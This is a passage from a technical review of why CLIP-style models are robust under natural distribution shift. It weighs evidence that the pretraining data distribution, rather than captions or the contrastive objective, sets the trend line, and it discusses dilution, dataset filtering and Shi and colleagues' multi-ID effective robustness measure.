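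For the comments, Li and colleagues could also hold the network design fixed while changing the objective. They used the same kind of language model with the same number of parameters, and placed the label either before the text, to train the model to predict the text from the label, or after it, to train the model to predict the label from the text. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% with the label first and 35.7% with the label last. Training the label-last model to predict the text as well made no difference (35.4%), so the benefit didn't come simply from modelling more of the input. However, ID accuracy was much lower with the label first (79.8%) than with it last (91.4%). The advantage over the best discriminative models was also much smaller. One that rebalances the classes during training reached 58.1% on the worst group of comments and came within half a point of the generative classifier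 on CelebA.

Li and colleagues also studied artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature and many noisy ones. When the core feature varied little within a class, the generative method relied on it and ignored the spurious feature. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both ID and OOD data. Xue and colleagues assumed nearly the reverse for contrastive training, where captions help because the core feature varies more than the spurious one. Both analyses imply that a training objective can improve robustness, but each ties the benefit to particular properties of the data.

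Pretraining without labels may help too. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 changes of style and weather, each at five strengths. Models pretrained on images alone were more robust than models pretrained with labels on a larger dataset. But the study measured robustness by the drop in accuracy rather than against a trend line, and the two groups of models differed in their pretraining images as well as their training objective. The ranking of the models also changed with the kind and strength of the shift.

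### Separating method from data

Researchers need two comparisons to tell the two explanations apart. In the first, they would train models on the same images, some with captions and others with labels, with enough models in each group to show a trend line. If the method produces CLIP's robustness, the caption-trained line should be clearly higher. In the second, they would train CLIP-style models on images from different sources. If the distribution of images matters most, the lines should separate by source whatever the method. Researchers also need a control for zero-shot use, such as running the label-trained model BiT zero-shot.

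Feuer and colleagues' figures include one pair of the second kind. Two CLIP-style models, each trained on about 14 million images, had nearly equal accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes, 75.1% for the one trained on YFCC and 74.1% for the one trained on LAION. On the shifted test sets, the YFCC model averaged 42.7% and the LAION model 52.3%. Two models are too few for a trend line, and their training sets differed in captions as well as images. The first comparison required ImageNet photographs with captions. The ImageNet-Captions dataset provided them by restoring the original Flickr text to nearly 450,000 ImageNet images.

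## The case that the distribution of pretraining images sets the trend line

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) built ImageNet-Captions to find out which of CLIP's differences from ordinary classifiers made it robust. They considered five candidates: the number of training images, the distribution of those images, language during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. They concluded that the distribution explains nearly all of the robustness gain. On their account, language helps only indirectly, because captions let researchers train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into classes.

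### The same photographs with captions and with labels

The standard ImageNet release does not include the sources of its photographs, but an older, larger release lists web addresses for 14.2 million images. Fang and colleagues selected the 642,147 Flickr images in that list that belonged to the standard release's 1,000 classes. They used a duplicate detector to keep only images that also appear in the standard training set, and they removed those with profane text. Each of the remaining 463,622 images had an ImageNet label and the title, description and tags written by its uploader. This text contains the name of the image's class in about 94% of cases.

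Fang and colleagues trained one model to match these photographs to their captions and another to predict their labels, using the same ResNet-50-style image network for both. They also trained models on subsets of the images to trace the trend line for each training method.

With all the images, the caption-trained model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model reached 48.7%. The table therefore compares caption-trained models with label-trained models that learned from fewer images and have similar ImageNet accuracy.

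| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text network | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

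The model trained only on these captions scores 1 to 1.5 points lower on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than expected from label-trained models with similar ImageNet accuracy, and about 2 points higher on ObjectNet. Captions may help slightly on ObjectNet, but that gain is far smaller than the gains of 35 points or more that OpenAI's CLIP showed on three of these test sets.

A text network learns much less from half a million Flickr captions than from the 400 million captions in CLIP's training data, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text network and an image network that started from random weights. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6% when the text network kept learning and to 38.3% when they froze it. Both models stayed close to the same trend lines. The trained text network therefore made the image network more accurate without increasing its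 effective robustness.

This experiment is limited because Flickr captions often describe their images poorly. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER". In Xue and colleagues' theory, captions improve robustness when they describe how the members of a class differ, but such captions are rare on Flickr. The result is strong evidence that ordinary user-written text doesn't produce robustness at this scale, but weaker evidence about captions written to describe images in detail.

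### The same web images without a text network

Fang and colleagues could use ImageNet-Captions to show that captions alone don't make a model robust, but they needed different images to test whether a model can become robust without captions. They chose YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP-style models trained on this set rise above the ImageNet line. They started from a network that other researchers had trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that matches altered versions of the same picture.

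They then labeled the images by searching the captions for class names, much as Feuer, Joshi and Hegde did. For this stage they kept only the images that matched exactly one ImageNet class, which left 1.7 million, or 11.4% of the total. The classes were very uneven, with one image in the rarest and 280,351 in the most common, so they sampled the classes equally while training the classifier.

A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. The classifier scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

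This seems to conflict with Feuer, Joshi and Hegde's 2022 finding that label-trained classifiers were always less robust than CLIP-style models on YFCC. However, their classifiers were not trained on the images without a matching class name, whereas Fang and colleagues' network had already been trained on all 14.8 million images. The extra images mattered at least for accuracy, since a classifier trained from scratch on the matched images alone reached only 5.7% on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison with CLIP.

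The experiment still uses language, because its labels come from captions, and SimCLR is itself a contrastive method. But the experiment shows that a model can match CLIP's robustness on these images without a text network, using language only to search the captions for class names.

### Prompts and the contrastive objective

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred prompt variations on one trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's phrases, bare class names, or class names surrounded by random words. They also varied the source of the class names, the number of synonyms and the number of phrases averaged together. Poor prompts lowered accuracy considerably. Some of them raised effective robustness, but by no more than mixing the model's answers with random guesses would. Such mixing lifts a model above the trend line only by lowering its accuracy on both test sets.

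These tests make it unlikely that CLIP's robustness comes from well-chosen phrases. But they don't compare a classifier computed from text with one fitted to labelled images, and that difference did affect robustness in Radford and colleagues' 16-image experiment.

To examine the effect of the contrastive objective, Fang and colleagues evaluated models trained on ImageNet with image-only contrastive methods, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. These models showed little or no effective robustness. Models trained with MAE, a non-contrastive method that teaches a model to fill in hidden parts of an image, did somewhat better but were still much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues left open why the MAE models did better.

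A closer test of CLIP's own objective replaced each ImageNet caption with a phrase such as "a photo of a [class name]". A CLIP model trained this way on all of ImageNet reached 76.6% accuracy and was only as robust as an ordinary classifier. Matching images to class names therefore gave no robustness advantage over predicting the class directly, as Xue and colleagues' theory predicts for captions that contain only the class name.

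### Six web sources

Fang and colleagues' positive evidence that the image distribution sets the trend line came from only two sources, ImageNet and YFCC. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six collections of captioned web images in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each collection, and varied the number of images and training passes to trace a trend line for each one.

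| Source | Origin | Pairs (millions) | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | None |
| LAION | Web pages collected by Common Crawl | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock images | 11.8 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | None |

On ImageNetV2, models trained on each of the six sources followed the same trend line. On the other three test sets, the lines differed by source, and no source produced the most robust models on all three. The carefully curated Wikipedia images had no advantage over images from minimally filtered web pages. All the models used the same training method and network, so these differences come from the data. But the sources differ in caption style as well as images, so the comparison does not separate the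 effects of the two.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model trained on several sources combines their strengths. When they trained on 7.5 million image-text pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the mixture's line fell between the lines of the two sources. When they changed the proportions while keeping the total at 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. They also trained models on equal amounts of data from all six sources, and on each shift these models were less robust than models trained on the best single source.

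Nguyen and colleagues call this dilution, and they advise against building a "diverse" dataset by sampling at random from every available source. But a mixture in this experiment is also more robust than its least robust source. Because RedCaps does best on ObjectNet and Shutterstock does best on ImageNet-Sketch, a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect might reasonably prefer a mixture.

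Nguyen and colleagues trained separate CLIP models on YFCC and LAION and averaged their outputs with equal weights. The combined model fell on the same trend line as a model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. The same method predicted the line for a mixture of three sources. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness by training one model on that source, without retraining on the whole collection.

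### A mathematical model of dilution

Nguyen and colleagues explain dilution with a simplified problem in which each image is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. An image from a given source equals yθ plus random noise, where θ is a direction that separates the classes in that source. The number ρ measures how strong the signal yθ is relative to the noise. A linear classifier trained on the source estimates θ with an error that shrinks as the number of images grows.

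Each test set also has a direction and a signal strength. The classifier does well on a test set if the direction it has learned is close to the test set's own. On the probit scale, its two accuracies satisfy approximately

Φ⁻¹(acc_ood) = slope · Φ⁻¹(acc_id),

where

slope = [cos(θ_ood, θ) · ρ_ood] / [cos(θ_id, θ) · ρ_id].

Here cos(θ_ood, θ) is the cosine of the angle between the OOD test set's direction and the training source's direction, which is 1 when they coincide. The number of training images and the training algorithm scale both accuracies by the same factor, so they cancel out of the slope. Adding images from the same source therefore moves a model along the line, and the slope changes only if the source does.

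Combining two sources produces a direction that is a weighted average of their directions. Suppose the ID and OOD test sets are equally noisy and their directions are 60° apart. Sources A and B lie between these directions, 10° and 25° from the ID direction. The formula gives slopes of 0.65 for A and 0.90 for B. An equal mixture is 17.5° from the ID direction and has a slope of 0.77. At 84% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy is 74% with A, 82% with B and 78% with the mixture.

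A linear classifier of this kind has only one direction, so it has to average the two sources. A large neural network has the capacity to learn separate features for sketches and photographs, and the proof does not show that it must dilute one with the other. The evidence that real networks do dilute them comes from the experiments, which used one moderately sized image network and at most 30 million pairs.

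### How few well-chosen images suffice

If the distribution matters more than the number of images, a small dataset from the right sources should be enough. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). They assembled a collection called JANuS from four parts: ImageNet-Captions images in those classes, supplemented with more than 50,000 newly labelled photographs; human-labelled images from OpenImages; and images from LAION and from YFCC whose captions matched a class name. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on different combinations and averaged their accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

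| Training data | Images (approximate) | ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet part of JANuS | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet and its 21,000-class version | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |

Feuer and colleagues report average accuracy and did not fit trend lines, but the table still contains evidence of effective robustness. The JANuS model has lower ID accuracy than the model trained on the same number of ImageNet images, but its OOD accuracy is 15 points higher, so no single rising trend line can fit both models. The largest dataset in the table, with about 12 million images, also produced a less robust model than 2.4 million images from mixed sources. The LAION and YFCC images may include drawings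 and sketches, which would make two of the four test sets less novel for these models.

The model trained on 2.4 million images had accuracy and average OOD accuracy comparable to those of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For a fixed list of 100 classes, this greatly reduces the data needed. But the smaller dataset still has about 24,000 images per class, and CLIP can classify images into almost any classes one can name, so the comparison is little evidence of how much data a general-purpose model needs.

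Feuer and colleagues dispute the view that only data matter. When trained on ImageNet alone, the older network VGG-16 averaged 26.6% accuracy on four shifted test sets, while the more recent VOLO-D5 averaged 59.4%. But VOLO-D5 was also 14 points more accurate on ImageNet. In addition, one of the four sets was ImageNet-A, which was filtered in a way that makes networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to zero. Both facts would widen the gap even if design had no effect on robustness in the other tests.

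### Filtering web data

Dataset builders usually start with a huge pool of web images and keep a fraction of them. Nguyen and colleagues' model predicts that filtering with a more robust model can raise the slope, if images are kept in proportion to how well they agree with the filter. A model trained on the filtered data should then have a slope between that of the filter and that of a model trained on the unfiltered data. They noted that nobody had yet checked whether CLIP, the usual filter, was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

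Results in *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) allow a rough check of the claim that the distribution of pretraining images sets the trend line. The researchers assembled a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and compared ways of selecting data from it, keeping the training procedure fixed at each of four scales. Their best filter kept pairs whose image and text matched well according to CLIP and whose image resembled those in ImageNet. At the second-largest scale, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 63.1% and average accuracy on six shifted test sets from 37.8% to 50.8%. At the largest scale, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% and average accuracy on the shifted sets from 61.2% to 67.9%.

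These gains in accuracy are large, but they are what one would expect if the models all lay on a single line. A straight line on the logit scale through the two unfiltered models predicts OOD accuracies of 52.4% and 68.5% for the filtered ones, slightly more than they achieved. OpenAI's CLIP, with 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the shifted sets, is also within half a point of this line. A line through two models is crude, especially because the two scales used networks of different sizes. Still, it suggests that CLIP was no more robust than a model trained on the raw pool. If so, Nguyen and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect that filtering with CLIP would raise the slope.

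This also complicates the claim that the distribution sets the line. The best filter changed the distribution considerably, discarding almost 90% of the pool and favouring images that resemble ImageNet's, yet the line barely moved. Some changes to the distribution evidently move the line much more than others.

In Gadre and colleagues' experiments at the second-largest scale, adding CC-12M, YFCC, RedCaps and Shutterstock to filtered data from the pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points. This is consistent with the dilution result, because a mixture can improve ID accuracy while its trend line stays between those of its sources.

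In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of using ImageNet to improve a web dataset. Adding ImageNet's training images to the dataset raised accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but not on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. Training a filter on ImageNet and using it to choose web images raised accuracy on ImageNet and all the shifted sets, probably because the second method draws from a much broader pool of images. Even so, their largest comparable model scored 68.8% on the shifted sets, about 2 points below the line through Gadre and colleagues' unfiltered models.

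More recent work on filtering also tends to compare raw accuracy. In *Filter Like You Test* (2025), for example, models trained with two different filters both average 30.3% on the shifted sets but score 36.7% and 38.2% on ImageNet. The model with the lower ImageNet score would rank slightly higher on effective robustness.

### Does the number of images matter?

To rule out training set size as the explanation, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which models trained on random subsets of a dataset stayed on the same trend line as models trained on the full dataset. But none of those subsets was larger than ImageNet, and CLIP's training set is more than 300 times the size of ImageNet.

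When Nguyen and colleagues doubled their mixture of YFCC and LAION from 15 million pairs to 30 million, the line barely changed. To argue that their results apply at CLIP's scale, they cite a report from the OpenCLIP project, an open reproduction of CLIP, that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models. This argument fits poorly with their own finding that different sources have different lines, though the two would be consistent on a test set such as ImageNetV2, where the lines for all their sources agreed.

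Differences between web datasets look smaller at larger scales, perhaps partly because accuracy is high. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four large CLIP models trained on differently curated datasets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R range from 6.3% to 9.5%, and the paper describes this as a sign that they handle changes of style about equally well. If these are error rates, the best model's odds of a correct answer are about 1.6 times the worst model's, a noticeable difference on the logit scale. The comparison also doesn't adjust for ID accuracy, so it can't show whether the four models share a trend line.

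In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that the number of pretraining images can matter. They pretrained networks on one dataset, fine-tuned them on iWildCam's wildlife photographs, and tested them on photographs from cameras absent from training. Miller and colleagues had found that pretrained models follow a higher line on this task. Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining. The line was clearly higher with 25,000 images and continued to rise with more.

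The effect did not continue indefinitely. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP models, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million pairs from YFCC or LAION were also on that line.

One possible explanation for the difference from the subsampling experiments is that adding images here changed the balance between sources. In those experiments, all the training images came from one source, so taking a subset left the distribution unchanged. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the amount of outside data while keeping the wildlife data fixed at about 130,000 images. Adding pretraining images therefore increased the outside source's influence, much as in Nguyen and colleagues' mixtures. If this is right, the number of images can matter when it changes that balance, even if it has no effect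 within a single source.

### What counts as a diverse dataset

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution, but they don't define a measure of diversity. If "diverse" just means that the data produce robust models, the explanation is circular. The most obvious measure is the number of sources. Nguyen and colleagues' mixture of six sources was the most diverse dataset they trained on by that measure, but on every shift a model trained on a single source was more robust.

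Ramanujan and colleagues tried several measures of diversity that don't depend on the outcome. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, they compared pretraining on more ImageNet classes with pretraining on more images per class. They also varied the number of subclasses in each class, for example by including more breeds under "dog". Neither affected robustness on the wildlife task. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were about as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, although every class in the final task was an animal. All these models were fine-tuned, and nearly all the comparisons were between sets of photographs, so the results may not apply to zero-shot models trained on mixed web images. Ramanujan and colleagues left open how to measure diversity in web data.

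Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, used a more specific definition, the number of visual styles. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs, including ImageNet-Captions, and added images in up to five other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and crude drawings from the Quickdraw dataset). They kept the training datasets comparable in size, then tested the models either on a style left out of training or on classes left out within a style.

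Training on more styles improved both accuracy on sketches and effective robustness. A model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of the test sketches correctly. A model also trained on the four other styles, but on none of the added sketches, reached 30.1%. Accuracy was 44.3% when training included sketches of the tested classes, so the other styles were only a partial substitute. Kempf and colleagues also added styles one at a time and found that some helped a great deal, while others made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

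Adding sketches of some classes to the training data could even make a model worse at recognising sketches of others. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of classes that were possible answers but were not themselves tested, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to label any sketch as one of the classes sketched in its training data. They then used sketches of classes that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

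Their experiments also provide some evidence against a purely data-based explanation. Classifiers trained on labels became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP models trained on similar data were more robust throughout. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason, but they did not test this directly. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had found almost no such advantage on ImageNet-Captions, where nearly all the images are photographs. Captions could conceivably help more when the training images vary in style, but the comparison by Kempf and colleagues is less clean because their classifiers also had a different list of classes to choose from.

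A style can be present in the training data without helping a model recognise new classes in that style. A model trained on all the styles correctly classified 50.7% of Quickdraw drawings from classes it had seen drawn that way, but only 1.7% from other classes. Removing the style's name from the captions didn't help. Kempf and colleagues found that the internal features the network used for these drawings overlapped less with those it used for other styles. The model had learned to recognise particular drawings, and what it had learned about the same objects from photographs and paintings did not carry over.

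## The case that the gain comes from the choice of in-distribution test set

Fang et al. and Nguyen et al. traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, but they measured that robustness as usual, against ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet's test set is in-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet but already somewhat out-of-distribution for a model trained on Flickr pictures or web pages. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) argued that this mismatch makes CLIP-style models look more robust than they are.

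### The same models against two test sets

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection that Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had used. They first plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet. The YFCC models' trend line was above the ImageNet models' line, except at very low accuracies, which agrees with the earlier finding. They then plotted the same ImageNetV2 scores against accuracy on a test set of YFCC images, and the ImageNet models' line was now mostly above the YFCC models' line. In each plot, the group that looked more robust was the one that had not trained on the source of the in-distribution test set.

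This happens because models tend to do best on images from the source they trained on. A model trained on YFCC can exploit patterns peculiar to YFCC, but these don't help it on ImageNet, where an ImageNet classifier can exploit the patterns peculiar to that dataset. The YFCC model's ImageNet accuracy is therefore low relative to its general ability, so the trend line predicts a lower OOD accuracy than the model achieves.

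Suppose one model is trained on ImageNet and another on YFCC. Each correctly classifies 70% of test images from its own source and 60% from the other's, and both score 58% on a shifted test set. Suppose also that trend lines have a slope of 1 on the logit scale. If ImageNet is the ID test set, the line through the ImageNet model predicts an OOD accuracy of 47% for a model that scores 60% on ImageNet. The YFCC model scores 58%, so it appears to have 11 points of effective robustness. If YFCC is the ID test set instead, by the same calculation, the ImageNet model appears to have the 11-point advantage.

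*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) provides independent evidence that the source of the ID test set matters this much. They searched LAION's captions for ImageNet class names and collected 822,000 matching images in 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on these images than on ImageNet, while zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about 2 points. Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how the images were chosen. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture and seem to have favoured typical examples, whereas the LAION images were selected by their captions. In almost two thirds of the classes, the LAION images were more varied than ImageNet's. Shirali and Hardt checked the captions with CLIP's text network, which may have favoured CLIP, but a search with a different text model gave similar results.

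### Controlling for both accuracies

Shi and colleagues proposed using one ID test set for each training source. They call the usual measure single-ID effective robustness and their own multi-ID effective robustness. With two ID accuracies x and y, the trend line becomes a plane on the logit scale:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

The multi-ID effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which its OOD accuracy exceeds the plane's prediction:

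ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)).

In the invented example, equal weights of 0.5 and b = −0.30 predict 58% for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

Unlike ImageNet, YFCC and LAION have text but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues labeled images by searching YFCC tags and full LAION captions for ImageNet class names. They kept the images that matched exactly one class. From each class with at least 100 such images, they set aside 50 for testing, which gave 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. Nobody checked the labels by hand. Each comparison used only the classes shared by all of its test sets.

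Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of the two ID accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained models on random subsets containing 5% to 50% of each dataset, and on mixtures of two datasets in various proportions. To compare ImageNet with LAION, they used 37 ImageNet models, 14 CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs, and 56 models trained on mixtures. They left out ImageNet-A because its filtering distorts the trend.

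| OOD test set | r² with ImageNet accuracy only | r² with both ID accuracies | LAION models' single-ID effective robustness (points) | LAION models' multi-ID effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | | | 5.96 | 0.00 |

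The single-ID figures understate the usual gap between ImageNet and LAION models. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to ordinary ImageNet models, but Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to all 107 models, so their line runs between the two groups. On average, ImageNet models are 5.05 points below it and LAION models are 5.96 points above it, a gap of 11 points. On ImageNet-R, the gap is 19 points. When the fit uses both ID accuracies, the average gap almost disappears.

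The YFCC models' average effective robustness also fell, but by less, from 2.59 points to 0.77. Their effective robustness was still 1.07 points on ImageNet-R and 1.27 on ObjectNet.

A comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet shows that the effect doesn't depend on captions or CLIP. Shi and colleagues tested 148 classifiers trained on labels by standard methods, some on CIFAR-10's small images, some on ImageNet and some on both, by mapping ImageNet classes to CIFAR-10's ten. Measured against CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, the ImageNet models were 3.91 points above the trend on CIFAR-10.2 and averaged 2.58 points above it over three re-created test sets. Measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, they were below the CIFAR-10 models. With both measures, their average effective robustness was 0.04 points. An ID test set that matched only some models' training data had made the others look robust.

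### Why the plane fits so well

Shi and colleagues concluded from these results that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. But fitting a plane to two groups of models can bring both groups' average effective robustness close to zero even if one group is much better on the shifted images.

In the invented example, suppose the YFCC model scores 70% on the shifted test set, 12 points more than the ImageNet model, and the ID accuracies are unchanged. A plane with a weight of −0.09 on ImageNet accuracy, 1.09 on YFCC accuracy and b = −0.04 fits both models. Because the weights add up to 1, it also fits the other models in each group if their three accuracies rise together by equal amounts on the logit scale. The YFCC model would then have zero multi-ID effective robustness despite its real advantage on the shifted images.

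The plane can do this because the difference between a model's two ID accuracies shows which dataset it trained on. A variable that recorded only the training dataset would have a similar effect, since least squares would set each group's average error to zero on the logit scale. But that variable would not explain why one group does better.

Real trend lines have different slopes, so the plane isn't guaranteed to fit well. Separate lines for the OOD accuracy of two groups need four numbers (two slopes and two intercepts), and the plane has only three. The close fit is therefore some evidence of regularity, but much less than one might infer from an r² of 0.982.

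Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical model leads to a more general form of this objection. In the model, a linear classifier trained on two sources learns a weighted combination of their two directions, apart from random error. On the probit scale, its accuracy on any test set is linear in those two weights, once they are scaled to allow for the error. If one ID test set matches each source and the sources have different directions, the two ID accuracies determine both weights. Accuracy on any other test set is then a linear function of the two ID accuracies, so models trained on either source, or on any mixture of them, must lie on a plane for every OOD test set, even if one source is far closer to that test set than the other.

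The plane predicts neural networks' accuracy within about 1 to 2 points on average, which is informative because these networks are not linear classifiers. A developer who knows a model's two ID accuracies can use the plane to forecast the model's performance on sketches. But Nguyen and colleagues' model, which assumes that the source of the training data determines robustness, predicts the same fit, so the fit is not evidence against that view.

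Shi and colleagues also refitted the plane without the models trained on mixtures and used it to predict those models' accuracy. For mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, the average prediction error rose from 1.19 to 1.56 points on ImageNet-R and from 1.47 to 2.91 points on ObjectNet. This shows that the plane is useful for models between the two groups, but it does little to distinguish the explanations, because adding LAION images would raise accuracy on both LAION and renditions whichever explanation is right.

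### Models left out of the fit

A stronger test is on models that were not used to fit the plane. Shi and colleagues downloaded several, including CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project and from the developers of SLIP, a method that combines the training objectives of CLIP and SimCLR.

| Models | Pretraining data | Average single-ID effective robustness (points) | Average multi-ID effective robustness (points) |
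|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC-15M | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| CLIP, from SLIP's developers | YFCC-15M | 5.35 | −1.34 |
| SLIP | YFCC-15M | 10.56 | 3.19 |

One impressive aspect of the LAION result is that the plane predicted well far outside the range of the models used to fit it. Those were CLIP models with ResNet image networks, trained on at most 15 million LAION pairs. The OpenCLIP models use a different design, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and were trained on about 27 times as many pairs. Measured against the plane, their effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 38.92 points to −1.31.

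On ImageNet-R, 7.49 of the original 39.80 points remained. The average of 1.30 hides this because small negative values on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet partly cancel it. The plane's mean absolute error was 2.63 points. The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION also share one design and have almost identical scores, so they count as little more than one data point.

These models still learned from LAION, so their position near the plane shows only that the relationship between LAION accuracy and OOD accuracy continues at a larger scale, much as models trained on more data from one source tend to stay on one line. It can't show why the relationship is higher for LAION than for ImageNet, since the plane already includes any advantage that comes from LAION's images.

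SLIP is the most interesting exception because its developers also trained CLIP models on the same 15 million YFCC pairs. SLIP led those CLIP models by 5.2 points on the single-ID measure and 4.5 points on the multi-ID measure. Controlling for accuracy on the second in-distribution test set lowered both methods' scores but removed little of the difference between them. The training method may therefore contribute to the gain, although Fang, Ilharco and colleagues had largely ruled out captions and CLIP's own objective as causes.

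Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about SLIP, because its SimCLR training uses altered versions of the images, which may change the training distribution. They gave a similar warning about WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. With WiSE-FT, fine-tuned LAION models kept an average of 4.68 points of multi-ID effective robustness, and 10.21 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

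### Renditions in the LAION test set

The LAION test set may also contain some of the same kinds of images as the OOD test sets. The caption search, unlike ImageNet's annotators, had no rule against drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions and applied them to a version of LAION without near-duplicates. The classifiers labeled 7.9% of LAION's images and 0.4% of ImageNet's training images as renditions at a strict threshold, and 13.9% and 1.2% at a looser one. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains renditions too, though the share could differ among images whose captions name an ImageNet class.

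If so, LAION accuracy partly measures the same skill that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test, so controlling for it would remove some of the effect under study.

These images have only a small direct effect on LAION accuracy. If a tenth of the test images are renditions, recognising 70% of them rather than 30% raises a model's score by only 4 points. But least squares can give LAION accuracy whatever weight best fits the OOD scores, so a difference of a few points in LAION accuracy can account for a very large difference on ImageNet-R.

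Whether this is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. If the question is whether CLIP handles images unlike anything in its training data, giving it credit for renditions it trained on would be wrong, and the LAION test set usefully corrects for them. But someone choosing a dataset wants to know whether LAION produces a better model for drawings than ImageNet does, and the adjustment would hide that benefit.

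### Limits of the method

The method's most serious practical limit is that it requires knowing what data every model was trained on. It can't be applied directly to CLIP, whose results started the debate, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Even with public data, Shi and colleagues compared only two sources at a time. In principle the plane can be extended to more dimensions, but each new source requires another test set and many more models to fit it.

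They also assumed that the two ID test sets are close to each other compared with the OOD test set. This is reasonable for ImageNet-Sketch, since both ID sources consist mostly of photographs, but doubtful for ImageNetV2. Shirali and Hardt measured a drop of 5 to 12 points between ImageNet and LAION images, which is about as large as the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues found between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. By that measure, the LAION test set is about as far from ImageNet as ImageNetV2 is, even though it is treated as ID and ImageNetV2 as OOD.

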